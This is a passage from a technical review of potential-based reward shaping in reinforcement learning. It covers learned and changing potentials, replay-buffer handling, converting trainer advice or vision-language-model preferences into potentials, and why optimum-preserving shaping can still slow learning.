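The optimal value function V\* would be an ideal potential, so several methods learn a rough version of it. Bahrpeyma describes a 2010 method by Grześ and Kudenko in which the agent, while learning to act, also learns a value function over a coarser abstraction of the state space and uses those values as the potential.

If the designer divides a grid of 100 × 100 cells into blocks of 10 × 10, the coarse value function has 100 values to learn instead of 10,000, so information about a reward spreads through it much faster. With γ = 0.99, moving from a block with value 0.5 to one with value 0.6 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094, while a move inside the first block gives −0.005. The main limitation is that coarse values that start at zero stay there until the agent finds a reward, so they can't help it find the first one.

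Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), whose method Bahrpeyma also reviews, use the agent's current value estimate itself as the potential. In the simplest case this only changes the speed of learning. For a fixed policy and a table of state values V, the error that drives each update becomes

r + γV(s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

so 2V changes exactly as an unshaped estimate would with twice the learning rate. An experiment that finds faster learning with such a potential should therefore also try a higher learning rate without it.

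Zou and colleagues (2019) learn the potential from other tasks. They train a network on the values of many tasks that share a state space, so that a few gradient updates adapt it to a new task. The tasks can have different actions because the potential depends only on the state. The designer can use the network unchanged, which gives a fixed potential, or adapt it while the agent learns, which gives a changing one.

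Adaptation matters when different states are promising in different tasks. If half of the training corridors reward the top exit and half the bottom one, the average optimal values of the three cells are 0.905, 0.9 and 0.905. A potential equal to these averages is almost flat and doesn't help the agent choose between the exits.

Other methods use outside information, such as a trainer's advice or a vision-language model's judgement of camera images. This information can guide the agent before it has found any reward, but can be wrong.

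### The rule for a changing potential

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may change at every step, provided the shaping reward has the form

F = γφ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − φ_t(s_t)

where φ_t is the version in use at step t. The program credits the agent with φ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) on arrival and must charge it the same number on departure. The intermediate terms then cancel as they do for a fixed potential. The usual conditions on bounded potentials and the end of an episode still apply.

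Suppose the agent arrives in a situation at step 3 and the program adds that situation's potential, 2, to the shaping reward. The network then trains on new data, and when the agent leaves, the program subtracts 5. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the two terms leave 0.9³ × (2 − 5), or about −2.19, in the return. The network raised the potential because the situation now looks more promising, but the agent is penalized for having been there. If the potential had fallen from 5 to 2, the agent would have kept a bonus for visiting a situation that turned out to be poor. The program should instead store the 2, subtract it on departure, and use the new value the next time the agent arrives.

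The same rule applies when a designer fades out the shaping with a weight w that falls over time. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, γw_{t+1}φ(s_{t+1}) − w_tφ(s_t), which treats the weighted potential as a single changing potential. Multiplying the whole shaping reward by the current weight is wrong. If w drops from 1 to 0.5 while the agent is in a state with potential 4, the program adds 4 when the agent enters the state but subtracts only 2 when it leaves.

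A potential over beliefs or reward-machine states doesn't count as changing in this sense, because the function stays fixed and only its input varies. For functions that do change, Bahrpeyma sorts the cases by what the change depends on:

| The potential changes with | What the cancelling sum supports |
|---|---|
| Time alone, on a fixed schedule | Invariance, with time as part of the state |
| A Markov summary, such as visit counts | Invariance, with the summary as part of the state |
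| The learner's own weights, policy or stored data | At most, invariance in a larger process that includes them |
| The whole history, with no adequate summary | A result about histories only |
| Data that arrived after the transition | Nothing, if only one of the two terms uses the new data |

Most learned potentials belong in the third row, where Bahrpeyma warns against claiming invariance for the original MDP. The warning is right about state values but seems too strict about returns. In an episodic task with correct pairing and a final potential of zero, shaping changes the return only by the starting state's potential, computed with the version in use when the episode starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. However, a state's value shifts by its potential under the current version, so a critic with one value per state has to average over the versions.

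Bahrpeyma also grades each method by the strongest guarantee that still holds for it. No reviewed method both adjusts its shaping reward according to measured task performance and provably preserves the optimal policy exactly. However, the sample isn't systematic, and Bahrpeyma sees no theoretical reason why a method could not do both.

### Replay buffers

Following the rule during each episode is not enough for a learner that reuses old transitions. Suppose actions L and R both lead from state A to state B, and the episode then ends. There is no discounting and no reward apart from shaping, so both actions are worth 0. A has potential 0. The agent tries L 50 times while B has potential 2. The network then raises B's potential to 5, and the agent tries R 50 times.

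A one-step learner gives B a single value, the average reward for leaving it. The results depend on what the program does with the stored rewards:

| Rewards in the buffer | Value of B | Score of L | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally recorded | −3.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both terms recomputed with the current network | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the arrival term recomputed | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The recorded rewards cancel on every real trajectory, but the learner still rates R 3 higher than L. The network's version acts like a hidden state, which causes the same kind of error as using a privileged potential with an aliased value function.

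Recomputing both terms with the same network removes the error. Every transition in the buffer is then shaped by the same fixed potential, so the 1999 theorem applies until the next update. Recomputing only the arrival term mixes two networks and adds a spurious 1.5 to every path into B, which is enough to make the agent pass up a real reward of 1.

Bahrpeyma separates three goals that people often confuse: pairing the potentials correctly, keeping an accurate record of the rewards the agent received, and giving the critic a steady target. No way of storing transitions achieves all three without a drawback, and Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares the options. For a one-step learner, the example supports recomputing both terms, even though this discards the historical rewards.

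The critic's target still jumps each time the program recomputes the potential. For a table of shaped values Q′, the sum Q′ + φ is the learner's implicit estimate of values in the original task. Replacing φ_old with φ_new changes this estimate by φ_new − φ_old in every state, which is like partly reinitialising the table. A better potential therefore adds its information to the learner's estimates, but they can converge only if the potential does too.

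A designer can instead freeze the potential for long periods and empty the replay buffer whenever the potential changes, but this discards data. If the learner adds up several rewards before bootstrapping, the program must either use correctly paired potentials from the original trajectory or recompute every shaping reward in the window with the same network.

### Drifting encoders and recurrent memory

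Many agents use an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a short list of features, and a designer may define the potential as a fixed formula over those features. If the encoder keeps training with the agent, the features of the same image change, so the potential changes too, even though its formula stays the same.

Deep value learners often keep two copies of their network. The online copy trains constantly, while the target copy follows it slowly and is used to estimate the value of the next state. If the potential comes from the same networks, a program can easily compute the arrival term with the target copy and the departure term with the online copy. If the online potential is 0.05 higher everywhere, the agent loses 0.05 for each state it passes through. With γ = 0.99, the discounted loss approaches 5 in a long episode. The agent loses less in a shorter episode, so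 it has an incentive to end episodes early.

Both potential terms in the shaping reward should come from the same copy of the network. For potentials based on the agent's own values, Bahrpeyma suggests using the target copy and updating the potential less often than the critic, but presents this as a precaution, not a proven solution.

With recurrent memory, the same network can give two different potentials for the same moment. Suppose the buffer stores episodes in chunks of 20 steps, and replay clears the memory at the start of each chunk. The last moment of one chunk is also the first of the next. At the end of the first chunk, the memory summarises 20 steps and the potential may be 2. At the start of the next, the memory is blank and the potential may be 0.5. Ignoring discounting, shaping then adds 2 when the agent reaches that moment but subtracts only 0.5 when it moves on, so the agent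 keeps 1.5 of shaping reward that it should have lost.

The program can prevent this mismatch by rerunning the network over each episode from the beginning whenever the network changes, and storing the new potentials with the transitions. If that takes too long, it can start each chunk some steps early so that the network's memory has time to fill, which reduces the mismatch but may not remove it.

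### Turning advice into a potential

A trainer may find it easier to reward good moves than to say how promising each state is. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such reward into a potential. The agent learns a second value function Φ(s,a) from the advice with its sign reversed, using the same kind of updates as for its ordinary values. The shaping reward is

γΦ_{t+1}(s′,a′) − Φ_t(s,a)

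Once Φ has converged, it satisfies the Bellman equation Φ(s,a) = −A(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′,a′)], where A is the advice. The average shaping reward, γE[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a), is therefore exactly A(s,a). The construction expresses the advice as a potential, but gives the agent the same incentive as an ordinary bonus. In the corridor, advice worth 1 for each downward move would again make moving back and forth between cells 3 and 2 better than leaving.

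Harutyunyan and colleagues nevertheless claimed policy invariance. They argued that the shaped and original values differ by Φ_0(s,a), the initial value of the second function, so starting it at zero would make the difference disappear. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian and colleagues traced the mistake to the starting point of the sum. For an action at step t, the terms cancel from t onwards and leave

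Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ_t(s,a)

The claimed formula is correct only for the very first action. After that, Φ_t is no longer zero, and like any potential that depends on the action, it can change which action looks best. The method already pairs the arrival and departure terms correctly, so no timing rule can repair it.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and a bad trainer who gave 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent with the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and starting with more random exploration didn't help. It failed because entering the goal from an adjacent square is worth 1, but repeatedly stepping away for the trainer's reward and coming back to that square is worth 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10.

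They then corrected the method by adding Φ_t back before the agent compares actions. The corrected agent found the optimal policy despite the bad advice, but with a good trainer it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. If both value functions are exact, the correction cancels the advice, so any remaining effect comes from one function lagging behind the other. Suppose an advised action gained 0.5 in shaped value when its Φ was −0.5, and Φ has since fallen to −0.8. The corrected score is 0.3 too low, so the advice counts against the action it recommended.

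The uncorrected method sped up learning with good advice in a 20 × 20 grid and in a cart-pole balancing task, but these results don't show that it is safe. In the grid, the trainer gave a reward of 1 for any attempt to move right or down, even against a wall, so a fully converged agent should prefer pushing against the wall to reaching the goal. The agent still reached the goal quickly, perhaps because the runs ended before both value functions had converged.

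Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the original task and Φ from the advice, and when it acts greedily it chooses the action with the largest value of

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner whose past experience includes following advice. If such a learner would converge to the optimal policy from any starting estimates, the agent will also converge to it.

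On the 2 × 2 grid, PIES found the optimal policy with the bad trainer and learned slightly faster with the good one. With good advice, it also beat the unshaped learner in the larger grid (50 runs) and the pole-balancing task (30 runs). But Behboudian and colleagues chose C separately for each case. On the small grid, the best value was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice, because the lower value removed the bad advice quickly. A user who doesn't know the quality of the advice has to guess C, and a poor guess makes training take longer. The long-run guarantee also depends on the underlying learner, so it is weaker with a neural network, which may not recover from bad early data.

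### Preferences from a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses one to learn a potential from a one-line description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." The program picks random pairs of images from the agent's past experience and asks the model which image is closer to the goal, or whether there is no difference. A second, smaller network learns a score r(I) for each image I. Under its training objective, the probability that image 1 beats image 2 is

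exp(r(I₁)) / ( exp(r(I₁)) + exp(r(I₂)) )

and training makes the observed answers as likely as possible. The potential is 0.9 times a sigmoid of the score, which keeps it between 0 and 0.9, below the goal's reward of 1. It is zero in terminal states.

Every 4,000 steps, the program collects 20 new comparisons, continues training the score network and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer. A run of a million steps therefore needs about 5,000 comparisons. The agent itself receives the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers. These positions largely determine the image, so the agent's critic should be able to represent the potential.

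The tasks came from two simulated robot benchmarks, Meta-World and the more cluttered Franka Kitchen. The agent earned 1 for every step in which the object was in its goal position, and only this original reward counted toward the results. Each method had five runs per task. To measure the accuracy of the preferences, the model compared 100 images per task in both orders. The table shows this accuracy and the effect of two ways of using the preferences, compared with the original reward alone. The direct method adds the learned score to the reward without turning it into a potential.

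| Task | Accuracy | Used as a potential | Used as a direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Much faster | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster | Faster |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
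| Switch on a light | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |

Always choosing the same position would score 49.5%, so the preferences for the drawer and door were no better than chance. On the button task, the learned potential beat a hand-designed reward that used information hidden from the agent.

The Meta-World model's 59.4% accuracy was enough for this because most of its errors came from a bias towards whichever image was shown second. If it never chose the image shown first in both orders, it chose the same image regardless of order for about 38% of the button pairs, and roughly three quarters of those choices were correct. Its answers for the other pairs depended only on the order, which was random in training, so they largely cancelled out. Accuracy doesn't explain the differences between benchmarks, though. Franka Kitchen had the most accurate preferences but slower and less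 reliable learning, probably because its tasks are harder to explore.

The researchers also replaced the model with a program that gave correct preferences at a rate they chose, and trained 20 agents per setting to open the door. Agents learned faster when the preferences were more accurate, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards. Below 50% accuracy, the potential tended to steer agents away from the goal and slowed early learning. Even when every preference was wrong, the agents eventually learned the task.

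The small size of the potential helps explain this recovery. The potential never exceeds 0.9, while an agent that keeps the door open can earn a discounted return of nearly 100, so wrong hints matter little once the agent has found the goal, though they matter much more before then. The wrong answers in this test were also random, whereas a real model may be wrong about the same kind of image every time.

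All the shaped agents in this test eventually outperformed those trained on the original reward alone, even the agents with entirely wrong preferences. The paper suggests that even misdirected shaping may improve exploration. But the shaped agents used a replay buffer of 200,000 transitions, while the unshaped ones used a million, which could account for some of the difference. Training agents with a constant potential and the smaller buffer would help separate the two explanations.

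### Does the guarantee cover the changing preferences?

The 2026 paper claims that its method preserves the optimal policy even though the potential keeps changing, citing Devlin and Kudenko's theorem. Bahrpeyma doesn't consider this established, because the published description leaves it unclear how the program recomputes old shaping rewards. If the program updates only the arrival term, the potentials don't cancel and neither theorem applies.

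The program more likely recomputes both terms, because the pseudocode recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated network and doesn't store the old potentials it would need to mix versions. In that case, the 1999 theorem covers each version of the potential separately, and a policy optimal under any one version is optimal for the original task. The 2012 rule describes a different procedure, in which each reward keeps the potentials from the moment the agent earned it.

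The time limit is a smaller concern because episodes end only after 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in Franka Kitchen. Even if the code did not set the final potential to zero, the leftover term, discounted to the start of the episode, would be at most 0.9 × 0.99^280, or about 0.05.

It remains unproven that the agent gets close to an optimal policy while the potential goes through nearly 250 versions in a million steps. The paper notes that frequent changes in the shaping reward may hinder convergence, and suggests designing agents that account for them. A simple test would be to freeze the potential halfway through training and check whether the agent's return under the original reward improves.

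## Why a potential that preserves the optimum can still slow learning

A fixed potential over fully observed states meets the conditions of the 1999 theorem if the shaping term uses the task's discount factor and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. An agent can still learn more slowly with such a potential than with none. The theorem guarantees only that the optimal policy is preserved, and the potential has most of its effect early in training, when the agent's estimates are still inaccurate.

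### Shaping as a choice of initial values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two tabular Q-learners. One starts with the values Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward. The other starts with Q₀(s,a) + φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If both process the same transitions, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

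Suppose the corridor's potentials are again 1, 2 and 3, with Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.9, and the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3. The shaped learner has an estimate of 0 and a target of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. The unshaped learner, initialized with the potentials, has an estimate of 2 and a target of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Both errors are 0.7. After any number of updates, the tables still differ by φ(s), so the next errors are also equal.

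The difference φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect any rule that chooses actions using only the differences between Q-values. One such rule is ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. With any such rule, the two learners behave identically throughout training. Wiewiora extends the result to other temporal-difference methods and recommends starting the Q-table at φ instead of shaping the reward.

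The result means that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged only relative to a learner that starts at φ, although *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) interprets it without that restriction. A learner that starts at zero without shaping may be much faster or much slower than the shaped learner.

### Why a network is different

A designer could train a neural network to output φ before learning begins, but this would not be equivalent to shaping. Suppose a network estimates a value as the product of two weights, and the potential is 2. With shaping, the weights start at 1 and 0, so the output is 0. With pretraining instead, they start at 1 and 2, so the output equals the potential. If the error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1 in both cases, the first output rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.52. The effect of an update depends on the current weights, so two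 networks can start with equivalent estimates and still learn differently.

Shaping is exactly equivalent to adding a fixed, untrained φ(s) to the network's output, because Q-learning computes the same errors and weight changes in both cases. The combined estimate can contain details of φ that the network could not represent by itself. Wiewiora suggested that this might help agents with a restricted representation of the state, but left the analysis to others. But the network has to learn Q\* − φ, so if φ has the wrong shape, the network must learn to cancel it.

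### The cost of a bad start

In a table, experience eventually overwrites a poor initial value, but this can take a long time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a correct target, an estimate that starts 100 too high comes within 1 of the correct value after 44 updates. Correction is much slower if the target contains the same error. In a state whose only action leads back to itself, each update removes a fraction 0.1 × (1 − γ) of the error, so with γ = 0.99 the same correction takes about 4,600 updates.

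The direction of the error matters too. If a potential is too high in a dead end, the agent goes there, collects data and corrects the estimate. If it is too low on the right path, the agent may stay away and never collect the data it needs. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-reaching tasks, where low initial values can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic initial values, the time grows only polynomially in deterministic environments.

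Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of a potential on the estimates from its effect on exploration. In their version of Mountain Car, all learners watched the same car, which chose its actions at random, so shaping could not influence the data. The learners used the same linear features but different potentials, each with its own tuned learning rate. Every five episodes, the researchers stopped learning and measured the return of each learner's greedy policy. The task gives −1 per step, so values closer to zero are better. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes:

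| Potential | First fifth of the run | Last fifth of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | −784.7 | −185.1 |
| Position, higher to the right | −378.5 | −290.3 |
| Height | −594.2 | −182.3 |

The goal is on the right, but the car first has to move left to build momentum. The position potential helped at first but later slowed learning, and near the end the shaped learner was more than 100 steps behind the unshaped one. The shaped learner's learning rate was half that of the others, which may explain part of the slow finish. In a second set of runs, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a potential based on speed. It was better than no shaping throughout, with −182.1 at the start and −150.2 at the end, compared with −818.6 and −193.2.

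### When the first rewards mislead

The potential φ = V\*, which makes the average reward zero for optimal actions and negative for all others, seems to be the best help a state potential can give. Müller and Kudenko tested it with tabular Q-learning on a 25 × 25 grid where only the goal gives a reward. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly, although the agent took much longer to become stable, because untried actions looked as good as optimal ones. A value just below zero removed this problem. (The paper prints it as 0.01, but the explanation requires −0.01.)

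The reason is visible in the first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the target for a move with shaped reward R′ is R′ + γQ₀, so the estimate rises only if

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

An agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value will repeat an action whose estimate rises and avoid one whose estimate falls. Müller and Kudenko therefore require that an action's estimate rise when the action increases the potential, fall when it decreases the potential, and not rise when it leaves the potential unchanged.

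Suppose γ = 0.95 and the potential rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, 48 moves away. The first correct move earns a shaping reward of 0.95 / 48, or about 0.020. If the Q-values start at 1, the threshold is 0.05, so the correct move's Q-value falls. If they start at −1, the threshold is −0.05. A step backwards from the halfway point earns about −0.045, which is above the threshold, so its Q-value rises and the agent learns to repeat the mistake.

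Even when the potential starts at 0, a correct move earns a positive shaping reward only for the first 19 of the 48 moves. After that, the discount on the new potential outweighs the gain.

### Continuous potentials and small steps

A negative potential has the opposite fault, because it can reward the agent for standing still or moving slightly away from the goal. Let φ be minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.99. At distance 10, standing still earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.10. Stepping back to 10.05 still earns about 0.05, and any retreat of less than about 0.10 earns a positive reward.

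Stepping forward to 9.95 earns more, about 0.15, so an agent that has tried both directions prefers advancing. But if its Q-values start at zero and it happens to retreat first, its estimate for retreating rises above zero and it keeps retreating. It has to explore to discover that advancing is better. The agent's choice does not affect its total shaping reward, which from distance 10 is 10 whether it advances or stands still forever, as long as the potential is zero at the goal.

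Adding 10 to the potential everywhere except at the goal changes the shaping rewards as follows:

| Distance | Potential | Forward 0.05 | Stand still | Back 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −distance | 0.2495 | 0.20 | 0.1505 |
| 10 | −distance | 0.1495 | 0.10 | 0.0505 |
| 5 | −distance | 0.0995 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 10 − distance | 0.1495 | 0.10 | 0.0505 |
| 10 | 10 − distance | 0.0495 | 0 | −0.0495 |
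| 5 | 10 − distance | −0.0005 | −0.05 | −0.0995 |

The shift fixes the signs at distance 10, but no constant fixes them at every distance. With this shift, retreats are still rewarded at distance 20, and even a step forward has a slightly negative reward at distance 5. The differences between the three moves stay the same, so the shift only changes how each move compares with the initial value of an action the agent hasn't tried.

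Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially, such as 32^φ, where φ is the original potential. The shaping reward is then positive whenever φ improves by more than a threshold that is the same in every state. With γ = 0.95, this threshold is about 0.015. Each correct move in the 48-move example improves φ by 0.021, so it gets a positive reward. With continuous states, improvements can be smaller than the threshold, and these still get a negative reward.

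### Deriving the shift

The task's own reward also affects the comparison with the initial values. Let r be the constant reward for an ordinary step. Müller and Kudenko define the shifted potential

φ_b(s) = φ(s) + b / (γ − 1)

for all non-terminal states. Between two such states, the constant contributes γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b to the shaping reward. A move therefore raises its estimate if r + b + γφ(s′) − φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀. Choosing

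b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

cancels both r and Q₀, leaving γφ(s′) − φ(s) > 0. Now only the potential determines which moves look good at first.

Scaling the potential can't achieve the same result. For the goal to look good and other terminal states to look bad, the potential just before the end must lie between r − (1 − γ)Q₀ and the goal's reward minus (1 − γ)Q₀, where r is the reward for any other step. With a goal reward of 1, r = 0 and Q₀ = 0, the potential must lie between 0 and 1. If the goal gives the same reward as any other step, no potential satisfies both limits, and the agent initially sees either all terminal states as attractive or all as unattractive.

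The shift can make this worse. The potential at a terminal state must stay at zero, so the reward for ending an episode changes by b/(1 − γ), which is 20b for γ = 0.95 and 100b for γ = 0.99. In the distance example, adding 10 corresponds to b = −0.1, and the shaping reward for the final step from distance 0.05 into the goal falls from +0.05 to −9.95.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, a learner with the recommended shift behaves like an unshaped one whose initial values are φ(s) + r/(1 − γ). The second term is the value of receiving r forever. If each step gives a reward of −1, this is the value of never reaching the goal, the worst possible outcome. Initial values of zero are optimistic in such a task, so they make the agent try everything, slowly but systematically. The shift removes this optimism and makes the agent depend more on the potential, which helps if the potential is good but also removes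 protection against a bad one.

### What the shift did in experiments

Müller and Kudenko tested the shift with tabular Q-learning on the grid and with DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, on two control problems. The matching values of b in the table are for initial Q-values of zero.

| Task | Reward per step | Matching b | Change in reward for ending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward of 1 at the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only the matching b converged |
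| Grid, cost per step | −1 | 1 | +20 | Runs converged very quickly or not at all |
| Cart Pole | +1 | −1 | −100 | b ≤ 0 helped; b > 0 failed |
| Mountain Car | −1 | 1 | +100 | Only b = 0 and b = 1 were reliable; b = 1 was best |

On the grid, γ was 0.95, the exploration rate was 0.05 and each of the five runs lasted 250,000 steps. Müller and Kudenko repeated the test with all Q-values starting at −1 and at 1. With the goal reward, the matching b is then −0.05 or 0.05, and again learning converged with no other tested value. The agent failed when the offset was wrong, even though the potential was based on the exact distance to the goal.

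When each step carried a penalty, the potential was also zero at the 250-step time limit, so the agent received the extra 20 wherever the episode stopped. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. Some runs with the wrong b improved late in training, which Müller and Kudenko attribute to the more systematic exploration that step penalties can produce.

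In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives 1 per step. The potential was highest when the pole was vertical and ignored the edge of the track. The shaped agents with b ≤ 0 learned faster and found better policies than the unshaped one, and the exact value of b mattered little. With b > 0, performance was close to zero. The formula suggests this is because b = 1, with γ = 0.99, adds 100 to the reward for letting the pole fall. Balancing the pole is still optimal, but the agent has to learn that it is worth even more than letting the pole fall.

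In Mountain Car, the potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect hint because the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction. With b = 1, the shift cancels the penalty for each step and adds 100 at the end, so the agent gets a large reward for reaching the goal. For the values that worked, results varied little across the ten runs per setting, and the agents didn't get stuck at the time limit as they had on the grid.

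The networks' initial outputs mostly lay between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, outputs in that range change the matching b by at most 0.01, so nearly all of the correction was for the reward per step. Müller and Kudenko didn't try to match the initial outputs, because a network's estimates for unvisited states can change whenever it trains on other states.

### Why ε-greedy exploration gets no easier

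*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* seems to contradict these speed-ups, because in the tabular case shaping does not change the paper's measure of how hard a task is for an ε-greedy agent.

In the tabular case, the myopic exploration gap compares the agent's current greedy policy with each better policy. For each pair, let c be the smallest number such that neither policy visits any state-action pair more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is the largest difference in return divided by √c, over all better policies. It is small if the improvements are small or if the agent rarely finds them while exploring. The bound on the number of episodes with a poor policy grows with 1/gap².

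With a zero potential at the end, shaping changes neither the visits nor the differences in return, so the gap stays the same. Other bonuses can change it. The paper considers a tree with H levels, where the agent chooses left or right at each level and only one leaf gives a reward. With 11 levels and ε = 0.1, an agent whose greedy choice is wrong at every node of the correct path has these values:

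| Reward | Gap | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the correct leaf | 0.0000003 | 10 trillion |
| 1/11 for each correct choice | 0.02 | 2,420 |
| Leaf reward with any potential-based shaping | 0.0000003 | 10 trillion |

Now let the potential be 1 on the correct path after the first choice and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The first correct choice gives +1, leaving the path later gives −1, and the potential cancels the reward at the leaf. Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal, but the gap still suggests that learning takes exponentially long.

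How quickly the agent learns depends on the initial Q-values. If they are all 0, the agent soon tries the correct first choice and learns that it is worth 1. Each time it leaves the path after that, it learns that doing so was a mistake, and it finds the optimal policy after a number of episodes proportional to H/ε. If the Q-values all start at −1, leaving the path looks no worse than staying on it. The agent then needs on the order of 2^(H−2) episodes to reach the leaf by luck, which is 512 for 11 levels and over half a million for 21.

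In Wiewiora's terms, the first agent is an unshaped learner that starts with the correct value of 1 on the path and 0 elsewhere. The second starts with 0 on the path and −1 elsewhere, and loses its only clue once experience corrects the −1 values to 0. The measure doesn't include initial values because the paper analyses an algorithm that refits its values to all the data before each episode and may assign any value to untried actions. The invariance therefore doesn't rule out speed-ups, but it implies that, for these learners, speed-ups come from the initial values and not from making better policies easier to find by random moves.

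For function approximation, the paper replaces the visit counts with average squared Bellman errors, where a Bellman error is the difference between a value estimate and its one-step target. The measure then depends on which functions the learner can represent. If this set shifts with the potential φ, so that it contains f − φ for every f it contained before, the Bellman errors and the gap don't change. A network of fixed size usually doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent the optimal values, so with a potential of the wrong shape, the guarantee may no longer apply even if the learner could represent the optimal values of the original task.

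### Shorter reward horizons

In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) argues that shaping helps by shortening the delay between an action and reliable feedback about it. He defines the reward horizon as the number of steps of reward an agent must add up to ensure that an action that is nearly best by that sum is also nearly best for the whole task. From cell 1 of the corridor, an agent without shaping needs three steps to see that moving down is better. With φ = V\*, it needs one, because moving down has a shaped reward of 0 and moving up has −0.81.

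Laud proves that this potential reduces the horizon to one in any task, using the same cancelling sum as leaf evaluation. A potential can also shorten the horizon without being right everywhere. Laud considers one that equals V\* at chosen subgoals and the lowest value in the task elsewhere, and it gives a horizon of n if the optimal policy is nearly always at a subgoal after n steps.

To show that a shorter horizon saves time, Laud analyses an algorithm that tries every plan of H steps from a state, fixes the first action of the best plan and then moves on to the states that action leads to. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4 plans for H = 1, 1,024 for H = 5 and over a million for H = 10. The algorithm can ignore states that good policies don't visit, so its running time doesn't depend on the size of the whole state space. Laud's count of policies is too low for random environments.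 With four actions and two possible outcomes of each, his formula gives 32 two-step policies, but there are 64, because the agent can respond differently to each outcome. A long horizon therefore takes even more computation than his formula implies, so the argument for shortening it still holds.

The tree shows the limit of this explanation. Its shaped version has a reward horizon of one, but an ε-greedy learner with initial values of −1 still takes exponentially long. Laud's algorithm benefits from the short horizon because it receives H as an input and looks only H steps ahead, whereas an ordinary Q-learner does not receive H.

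### How a good potential can save samples

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* cites a 2022 proof by Gupta and colleagues that certain forms of shaping make model-based learners more efficient. These learners estimate how the environment works and plan with that estimate.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, instead change the objective of an ordinary learner. They note that even with φ = V\*, a standard algorithm given the shaping rewards still tries to work out the long-term consequences. The number of samples needed for this grows at least quadratically with the horizon. Their method, HuRL, takes a guess h(s) at the optimal value and trains the agent with

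reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward and the guess for the next state. If γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − λγ) falls from 100 steps at λ = 1 to about 9 at λ = 0.9 and 2 at λ = 0.5.

Subtracting h(s) from the values of HuRL's new task gives exactly the values of a task with the shaping reward γh(s′) − h(s) and a discount factor of λγ. HuRL therefore introduces a discount mismatch on purpose. This makes the learner's problem easier and reduces variance, but the optimal policy can change if the guess h is wrong.

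In the corridor, the potentials 1, 2 and 3 are harmless with ordinary shaping. If HuRL uses them as guesses, the agent moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever unless λ is above about 0.92. The true values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 lead to the right policy for any λ.

An inaccurate guess at the optimal values can still lead to the optimal policy. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues used the values of two poor policies as guesses, one short-sighted and one random. The short-sighted policy earned more from the starting state, but at λ = 0.5 its values led to the wrong policy, while the random policy's values led to the right one because they rose in the same direction as the optimal values. HuRL raises λ during training, so the agent relies on the guess at first and gradually returns to the original objective. If λ reaches 1, the guess no longer affects which policy is optimal, but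 the agent then has to solve the original long-horizon problem, starting from what it has learned so far.

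## Experiments with neural networks

When values are stored in a table, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to choosing different initial values. No comparable result predicts whether a potential will speed up a neural network's training, so the evidence has to come from experiments, and it is mixed. Potentials have helped in many control tasks, and on a humanoid robot they were much easier to tune than ordinary bonuses. The clearest failures come from converting exploration bonuses into potentials. In a difficult game, the agent learned less from the converted bonuses than from the original bonus.

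### A humanoid robot learning to run

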